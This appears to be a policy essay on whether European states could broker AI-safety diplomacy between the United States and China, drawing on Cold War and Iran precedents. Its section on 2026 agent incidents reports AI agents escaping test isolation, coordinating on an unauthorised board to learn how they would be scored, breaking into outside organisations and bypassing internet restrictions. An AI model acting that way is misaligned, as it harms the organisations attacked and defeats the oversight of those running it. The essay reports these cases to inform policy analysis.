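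American and Chinese concerns about AI conflict over chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the new export curbs in the same week that Xi and Trump promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. American officials see the curbs as protecting the lead that Bessent considers the best defence, while Chinese officials see them as one of the main problems that AI talks should solve.

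### Scientists and the public

Scientists from the two countries agree more than their governments do. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own. Participants at another meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 again called for red lines that other countries could verify. These scientists chose to attend, so they do not represent everyone in the field.

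The Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's. Singer concludes that concern about the worst risks is "no longer one-sided". This is better evidence than a joint statement, because two groups with different employers ran tests and got similar results. It is still weaker than what physicists could offer in the 1960s, since a test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous but not how likely anyone is to die.

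The Chinese public is much more optimistic about AI than the American public. In late 2025 the public relations firm Edelman polled 5,000 people in five countries, and 87 per cent of the Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent of the Americans. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked nearly 24,000 people in 32 countries whether AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 83 per cent of respondents in China said they did, compared with 39 per cent in the United States.

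The Chinese figures are probably too high, because Ipsos's sample there was more urban and better educated than the population, and respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology the government promotes. But the gap is too large for these biases to explain it fully. The polls also measure general trust, so they cannot show whether people in the two countries worry about the same dangers.

If these polls are right, public pressure for an agreement would come mostly from Americans, although in the official positions it is Xi who talks about control and Trump who talks about winning.

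### The agent incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test would be scored.

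Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A government would have known much sooner that its own missile had crossed a border.

Other laboratories then reported similar cases. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, and the company said it would pause training and much other work on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

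These incidents were accidents that came close to loss of control. Nobody had ordered the intrusions, and the operators did not notice some of them in time, but the companies could still stop the agents once they knew.

Trump and Xi agreed to talk in May, before the companies had disclosed any of the incidents, so the incidents cannot have caused the US–China dialogue. In May American officials were more concerned about misuse. Anthropic's Mythos and other new models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent had warned that attackers might use AI against American banks. The incidents seem to have changed what the two governments discussed. In September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, the United States proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of incidents.

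They had much less effect on Trump's view of regulation. In mid-September, after several heads of AI companies had called for a slower pace, he said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). By November he sounded milder and told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails", though he would not accept rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Ten days later in Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" and again rejected global regulation.

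His administration has therefore responded to the incidents without trying to slow development. A new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is working out how companies should report breaches and other incidents. Lee and Hedlin point out that the task force cannot impose rules itself and that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. The White House accord that six companies signed in September does not require them to do so either. OpenAI's own pause slowed development more than anything the government asked for.

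Xi's response is harder to trace. He was already talking about human control, and the best-documented incidents involved American companies, so he could cite them without changing his position. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), quoting Xinhua, reports that he told Trump much the same in Shenzhen.

### Can a broker work when the fears differ?

The case against a broker is that no third party can create a common interest. A European diplomat could find wording that both leaders would accept, but Trump would still want no global rules and Xi would still want chips. The 2024 Geneva talks support this argument. According to Singer, the Americans came to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese came to get export controls lifted. Meeting in a European city made no difference. Singer also thinks the United States should refuse any deal that trades chips for safety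 promises, which would rule out the kind of exchange that worked at Helsinki.

The case for a European broker rests on disagreement between the great powers. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel by themselves because neither wants a surprise from the other, and they have little use for a European where they already agree. In Berlin, the four powers could not even agree on which area they were discussing, but Bahr helped them reach an agreement that let West Berliners visit relatives in the East. At Geneva, the neutral states found a place for domestic law that both sides could accept, although each wanted it for different reasons.

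Each argument is right about a different subject. When two governments disagree about which danger matters most, a broker can propose an agenda that covers both, but there is no basis for a compromise if one government rejects the purpose of a rule. Trump rejects international limits on AI development, so a European plan to slow it would fail for now. Xi has asked for laws and human control, but has not offered to slow development either.

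Testing and incident reports are more promising. Singer wants Washington and Beijing to discuss how they test models for extreme risks, such as how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave, without revealing details that would help an attacker. They could do this without agreeing on whether AI might one day escape control. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy likewise argue that the two governments need to talk regularly.

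Even the disagreement over what to call the technology is a fairly small obstacle. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording and that all parties could "seek consensus" as the technology develops, Mint reported. Officials who disagree on whether to call something AI or super intelligence can still agree to report when an intrusion happened, which computers were involved and whether it has stopped. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington might call it an accident and Beijing might call it a loss of control, but the hospital would need the same information either way.

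## Which conditions hold for AI diplomacy between the United States and China

The table marks ten cases against the six conditions. "Present" means a condition held at the stage that decided the result. The marks are rough judgements, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| Case and result | Both powers gain | Both accept the Europeans | Europeans hold something | Europeans agree | Compliance can be checked | Europeans can deliver alone |
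|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Vietnam, 1964–67: no talks | Absent: Washington rejected neutralisation | Partial: as messenger only | Partial: access to Hanoi | Absent: France acted alone | Partial: bombing visible, infiltration less so | Present: needed no permission |
| Berlin and the eastern treaties, 1969–72: agreed | Present: borders for access | Partial: Washington uneasy | Present: recognition of borders | Partial: London and Paris not told | Present: travellers could tell | Partial: Berlin needed four powers |
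| Final Act, 1972–75: agreed | Partial: Moscow keen, Washington indifferent | Present: each state had a veto | Present: consent to the summit | Present: the Nine mostly held | Partial: dissidents reported breaches | Present: could sign or refuse |
| Follow-up meetings, 1977–89: mixed | Partial: weak in 1977, stronger by 1983 | Present: same rules | Present: support for a disarmament conference | Partial: split in late 1981 | Partial: monitors reported breaches | Partial: Washington had to stay |
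| Stockholm rules, 1984–86: agreed | Present: after Gorbachev | Present: all 35 took part | Present: exercises on their soil | Present: joint NATO proposal | Present: inspectors | Partial: superpower armies had to comply |
| Test ban, 1958–63: partial ban | Present: both feared testing's effects | Partial: Britain had to ask | Partial: Christmas Island | Absent: France refused to sign | Present: except underground | Partial: Britain relied on American help |
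| Missiles in Europe, 1977–87: agreed | Present: by 1987 | Partial: allies not at the table | Present: missile sites | Partial: Belgium and the Netherlands delayed | Present: missiles could be counted | Partial: only their own sites and missiles |
| E3 and Iran, 2003–05: failed | Absent: Washington would not bargain | Partial: Washington tolerated it | Partial: influence over UN referral | Present: despite some strain | Partial: Iran had hidden work | Absent: trade needed Washington |
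| Iran deal, 2006–15: agreed | Present: from 2013 | Present: as spokesman and chair | Present: oil embargo | Partial: France objected | Present: inspectors | Partial: EU sanctions, but not banks |
| Iran, 2018–26: failed | Partial: brief memorandum in 2026 | Absent: Iran preferred others | Partial: veto on lifting UN sanctions | Partial: split over the war | Absent: inspectors kept out | Absent: banks feared Washington |

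Two conditions best distinguish the agreements from the failures. Both powers gained something from every agreement, although Kissinger cared little about the Final Act. The Europeans could also usually offer something that one of the powers badly needed, such as recognition of a border or an end to the EU's oil embargo. The test ban is the main exception to this second condition, since Macmillan had little to offer beyond an island that Kennedy wanted to use.

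European unity explains less about why mediation succeeded or failed. The E3 stayed together in 2005 and got no agreement, while Bahr helped to settle Berlin without telling London or Paris. Freedom to act alone was not enough either, since France needed nobody's permission to carry messages to Hanoi and its effort still failed. But the Europeans lacked that freedom in both Iran failures. They could not deliver what they offered without Washington, and no other advantage made up for this.

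These ten cases were chosen because Europeans took part, so they cannot prove causes. It is easy to conclude that two governments wanted a deal once they have signed one. The cases overlap, since three come from the Helsinki process and three from the dispute with Iran. They also leave out agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union reached without a broker, such as their 1971 promise to report nuclear accidents.

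### Does either power want a broker?

Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, published short forecasts by fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, four days before the White House released its September fact sheet. Kevin Allison expected at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for more talks, which is close to what Washington and Beijing announced. He saw no path to more because the two governments define risk differently and Beijing cares most about protecting the Communist Party.

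His colleague Emily Otto was more hopeful about loss of control. She argued that either government would frantically try to stop a self-improving system that had gone catastrophically wrong. That gives both governments a reason to want early warning, but not necessarily to accept limits before anything has gone wrong.

Neither warnings nor declarations seem to need European mediation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that Biden and Xi negotiated only the timing and setting of their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Each had already decided, for his own reasons, to keep humans in control of those weapons. A mediator would be more useful on chips and export controls, which were still in dispute after the Shenzhen meeting (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But Washington least wants outside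 help on these subjects.

The Trump administration has recently been more willing to exchange information about AI incidents with China than with its allies as a group. In September and October 2026, the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, asked the G7 governments to set up a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. The United States wanted to wait for its own assessment and would not join the other six in a statement, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relayed a Politico Europe report. An unnamed White House official called the plan vague and worried about bureaucracy. France intends to try again in December.

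Chinese officials like larger forums, especially those that China leads. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Chinese scholars have also held a series of dialogues with European experts on how to keep military AI from causing unintended escalation, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing.

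Trump and Xi already have direct contact. They are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. In November they issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin, and the European Commission said only that it was following information about the talks, according to Fakti's *Brussels Does Not Comment on Trump's Friendships*. Both powers might accept a European expert or host, but neither has asked for a European broker.

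### Chip machines, market rules and testers

Europe's most valuable asset in AI is its chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells the lithography machines needed to print the most advanced chips. China wants these machines and the United States wants to keep them out of China, so the Dutch government's control over their export matters to both countries.

The Netherlands could not trade its lithography machines freely, however. In 2019, after American lobbying, it let the licence for the first sale to China lapse. American rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. The United States eased some chip controls in May 2026 but kept its strict control over advanced lithography, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. If the Dutch offered Beijing machines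 in return for a promise on AI safety, Washington could probably stop the sale. INSTEX failed partly because European promises depended on American tolerance, and here Washington objects to the goods themselves.

Europeans could instead threaten to withhold equipment from the United States, whose technology companies also depend on it. The Brookings study of middle powers advises against using these assets for pressure, because that would invite the confrontation its strategy is meant to avoid. Washington could respond with conditions on advanced chips, restrictions in cloud contracts or pressure through security ties.

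European users are exposed to American export controls. In June 2026 a US order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the US government lifted the controls.

The EU can act more freely in its own market. Its AI Act covers American and Chinese companies alike if they offer general-purpose models there. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, order a company to withdraw it. Makers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Commission. No US federal law specifically requires such reports, so the Commission could receive a formal report of an incident that the US government would hear about only if the company volunteered it.

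That information would be useful to both powers, but confidentiality rules would limit what the Commission could pass on. The Act also excludes military systems and gives the Commission less control over models that a company uses only internally. The best-known incidents of 2026 began during companies' own tests.

Some researchers think Europeans could use market rules more ambitiously. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends promoting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a global safety baseline. It lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic as signatories, but no Chinese company. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) argues that countries also have leverage if they control large markets, public purchasing, technical standards or energy.

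This leverage is real, since American companies have changed their behaviour to keep access to European customers. But it works on companies one at a time and could anger their government. Ronan Murphy of CEPA said in Decode39's *There is space for Europe between Washington and Beijing* that the Trump administration sees European regulation as an offensive against American firms. If the Commission fined an American laboratory, it would find it harder to chair talks with Washington soon afterwards.

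Britain's best asset is its experience in testing models. According to Lee and Hedlin, its AI Security Institute has a budget of nearly $90 million a year, compared with $15 million for the main American testing agency, while China has no single equivalent because several agencies share the work. Britain could teach both powers its testing methods without permission from either. It would still need access to unreleased models, and most of the leading ones belong to American companies.

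### Would Europeans keep a common position?

European positions on sharing incident reports seem fairly close. Britain, Germany and Italy were among the six governments that would apparently have signed the French statement to the G7. Europeans find it harder to agree on how closely to follow Washington.

Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, shows the difficulty. France at first opposed joining, and the EU signed only in late June 2026. By November the United States wanted to turn the initiative into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and risks to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

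Britain has no law like the AI Act and does not have to follow EU positions. In February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, which France, Germany and China signed.

The Nine held together at Geneva partly because their officials had worked on the same few questions for years. AI has had much less attention from European leaders. They first discussed it at an EU summit in Dublin in autumn 2026, four years after ChatGPT appeared. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told them he sees a 10 to 20 per cent risk that AI will eventually wipe out humanity. The Latvian prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, had said on arrival that there were far more important matters. The discussion soon turned to who should represent the EU in peace talks between Russia and Ukraine, according to Antena 3's Romanian summary of a Politico article.

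### Centrifuges and computing power

Proposals to limit AI usually start with computing power because chips, like centrifuges, are physical objects that inspectors can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would cap the number of calculations in a training run and have inspectors track AI chips and check how they are used. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence.

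A rough calculation shows that a training run of 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, could be hidden in an ordinary factory. If a good chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second during training, the run would take one chip about 290,000 days, ten thousand chips a month, and one thousand chips less than ten months. A thousand chips need only about 1.5 megawatts.

A run a hundred times larger would keep 100,000 chips busy for almost ten months and use around 150 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from satellites or the electricity company. Inspectors could therefore hope to catch the largest secret runs but would miss many smaller ones.

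Enriched uranium is easier to track than AI chips and models. At Natanz, inspectors could weigh the uranium going in and coming out, and dust in the building could reveal how far Iran had enriched it. Chips leave no such trace, so inspectors would need trustworthy logs or special devices on the chips to tell training from ordinary use. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium by shipping it to Russia in December 2015, but a company could hand over a model and keep a copy.

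The smaller runs may also become more dangerous. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that better algorithms and hardware make it easier to train a potentially lethal AI, so the draft would restrict some research as well. Inspectors would have to monitor researchers to enforce this, because they could not check it by counting machines. Such monitoring is far more intrusive than anything Iran accepted at its declared plants.

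*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asks whether a limit on AI could be verified and, if so, whether states would accept the necessary monitoring. It suggests that steering AI's development may be more feasible than restricting what it can do. Washington and Beijing could begin with promises that need little inspection. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company's network, Beijing could partly check Washington's report of the incident against the company's own records. It could not check in the same way whether an American officer had approved a drone strike.

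### Negotiating for years

The CSCE took 32 months from the first meeting at Dipoli to the last in Geneva. A negotiation of that length beginning in December 2026 would end in August 2029. In April 2024, 32 months before that starting date, American and Chinese officials had not yet held their first AI meeting in Geneva. MIRI believed its draft would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect at once, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it.

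Long negotiations sometimes make a quick agreement possible later. Negotiators in Moscow agreed the text of the test-ban treaty between 15 and 25 July 1963, after almost five years of argument over what instruments could detect. If that work had started only when Khrushchev and Kennedy wanted a treaty, the negotiators would probably have missed the chance. American and Chinese AI testers could compare methods now, before a serious accident makes their leaders want a quick agreement.

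In the Iran talks, the 2013 interim deal also gave diplomats time by stopping the most worrying enrichment. An AI equivalent would require both powers to hold back their companies. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) concluded from the September summit that neither power intended to slow down. The summit extended the trade truce by only two months, so relations may not stay calm long enough for a negotiation as long as Helsinki's.

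A short main text with technical annexes would suit AI better if officials could revise the annexes without reopening the whole agreement. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that governments negotiate a single framework with annexes, including a common way to evaluate advanced models. The plan also covers poorer countries' access to AI and differences between national rules, which would probably slow the negotiations. The United States and China could start with an annex that covers only model testing.

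### A Helsinki process for the two powers

Several people have wanted Europe to repeat the Helsinki process. Sauli Niinistö, then president of Finland, spoke in Berlin in 2021 of "the letter, the model, and the spirit of Helsinki" (McDonagh, 2026). *The EU can play a crucial role in averting armed conflict*, a South China Morning Post opinion article from the same period, urged the EU to launch a similar process between the United States and China to reduce risks and manage crises. Like Niinistö's proposal, the article was not about AI, but it cited Europe's part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement as evidence of European skill.

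Those two examples give the case little support, because both groups coordinate export controls and China has never belonged to Wassenaar. They show that Europeans can organise suppliers, but not that they can broker between rivals.

A more serious objection is that neither Washington nor Beijing is asking for a European conference on AI. In 1972 the Soviet Union badly wanted a European security conference, so Europeans could demand something in return for attending. China wants relief from chip controls, but only the United States can grant most of it, so Europeans have no obvious way to arrange an exchange like the one that worked at Helsinki.

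In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) proposes that the EU start a global treaty organisation that deals only with catastrophic risks and leaves out human rights and other values that divide governments. Its members would be states and large companies. The organisation would get its power from a central register of the interfaces through which advanced AI connects to other software, and could cut off companies that broke the rules.

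Leaving out values would make it easier for China to join, but it would also remove much of what Western governments bargained for at Helsinki. The register also has a technical weakness, because anyone can download an open Chinese model and run it without asking a company for access. Bayer accepts that her system would only make attacks harder. She also argues that compromise is easier while the danger is distant. But a distant danger equally gives governments a reason to wait.

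### Coalitions of middle powers

Other proposals would have middle powers act together instead of mediating. Emerson (2026), in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, argues for a coalition in which the EU would play a major part, following a speech by Canadian prime minister Mark Carney at Davos in January 2026. Emerson writes about world order in general. In Ottawa, AI policy specialists discussed a coalition to set safety rules, perhaps under Canadian leadership, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Some privately doubted that the United States was acting in good faith.

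The most drastic plan appears in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, published on the forum LessWrong. Members of the proposed agreement would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. Penalties would grow with the danger of an outsider's research, up to complete economic isolation, and members could claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population.

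The population threshold is harder to reach than the output threshold. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada produce more than a quarter of world output but have only about 735 million people, or 9 per cent of the world's population. They would need roughly 900 million more, so they would probably have to recruit India or a group of countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. Many of those governments want cheaper access to AI and have little reason to join an embargo on the countries that supply it.

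Washington might also treat a rival grouping as hostile. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter telling countries that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter may never have been sent, but its wording was broad enough to cover a European project unrelated to China. Murphy advised working on AI governance with the United States and like-minded allies. He did not think Europe could dictate the rules, but he did not accept that they were a matter for Washington and Beijing alone.

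A coalition that threatened both powers would also struggle to mediate between them. The EU combined the two roles with Iran, imposing an oil embargo and then chairing the talks, but it was pressing a weaker country with American support. No coalition of middle powers has that advantage over the United States and China together.

### Work that could transfer

Drafting is the easiest mediation task to adapt, because a text can be useful without its author joining the talks. The neutral states at the CSCE repeatedly wrote compromise drafts that neither alliance would have wanted to propose first. A European government could publish a one-page form for incident reports, and American and Chinese officials could copy the questions they liked. The drafters would have something to build on, since ICT4Peace lists incident reporting among the safety measures on which it says the two powers increasingly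 agree.

Technical annexes may suit Europeans even better. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls talks on testing for dangerous abilities "delicate but doable", but cautions that working out how to test for an ability can be close to working out how to build it. British, French or other European specialists could try a test on openly available models first and share only the parts that help with safety, so neither power would have to show the other its best model.

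Europeans could also keep regular meetings going, though not the bilateral talks between the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recommends bringing Chinese experts into existing AI safety forums as an important first step. These meetings could continue even if Washington or Beijing cancelled an official round over Taiwan or chips. The CSCE kept going because no meeting could end until the next had been scheduled, but the United States and China would both have to agree to such a rule.

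Carrying messages seems much less useful when the presidents meet several times a year, although that could change quickly if relations broke down. American controls would limit the trade or technology Europeans could promise. Europeans also could not recreate the Iran deal's enforcement mechanism. Snapback prevented Russia and China from using their vetoes to protect Iran, but the United States and China would be very unlikely to give up the vetoes that protect them. A European chair could record that either country had failed to report an incident, but could not impose a penalty.
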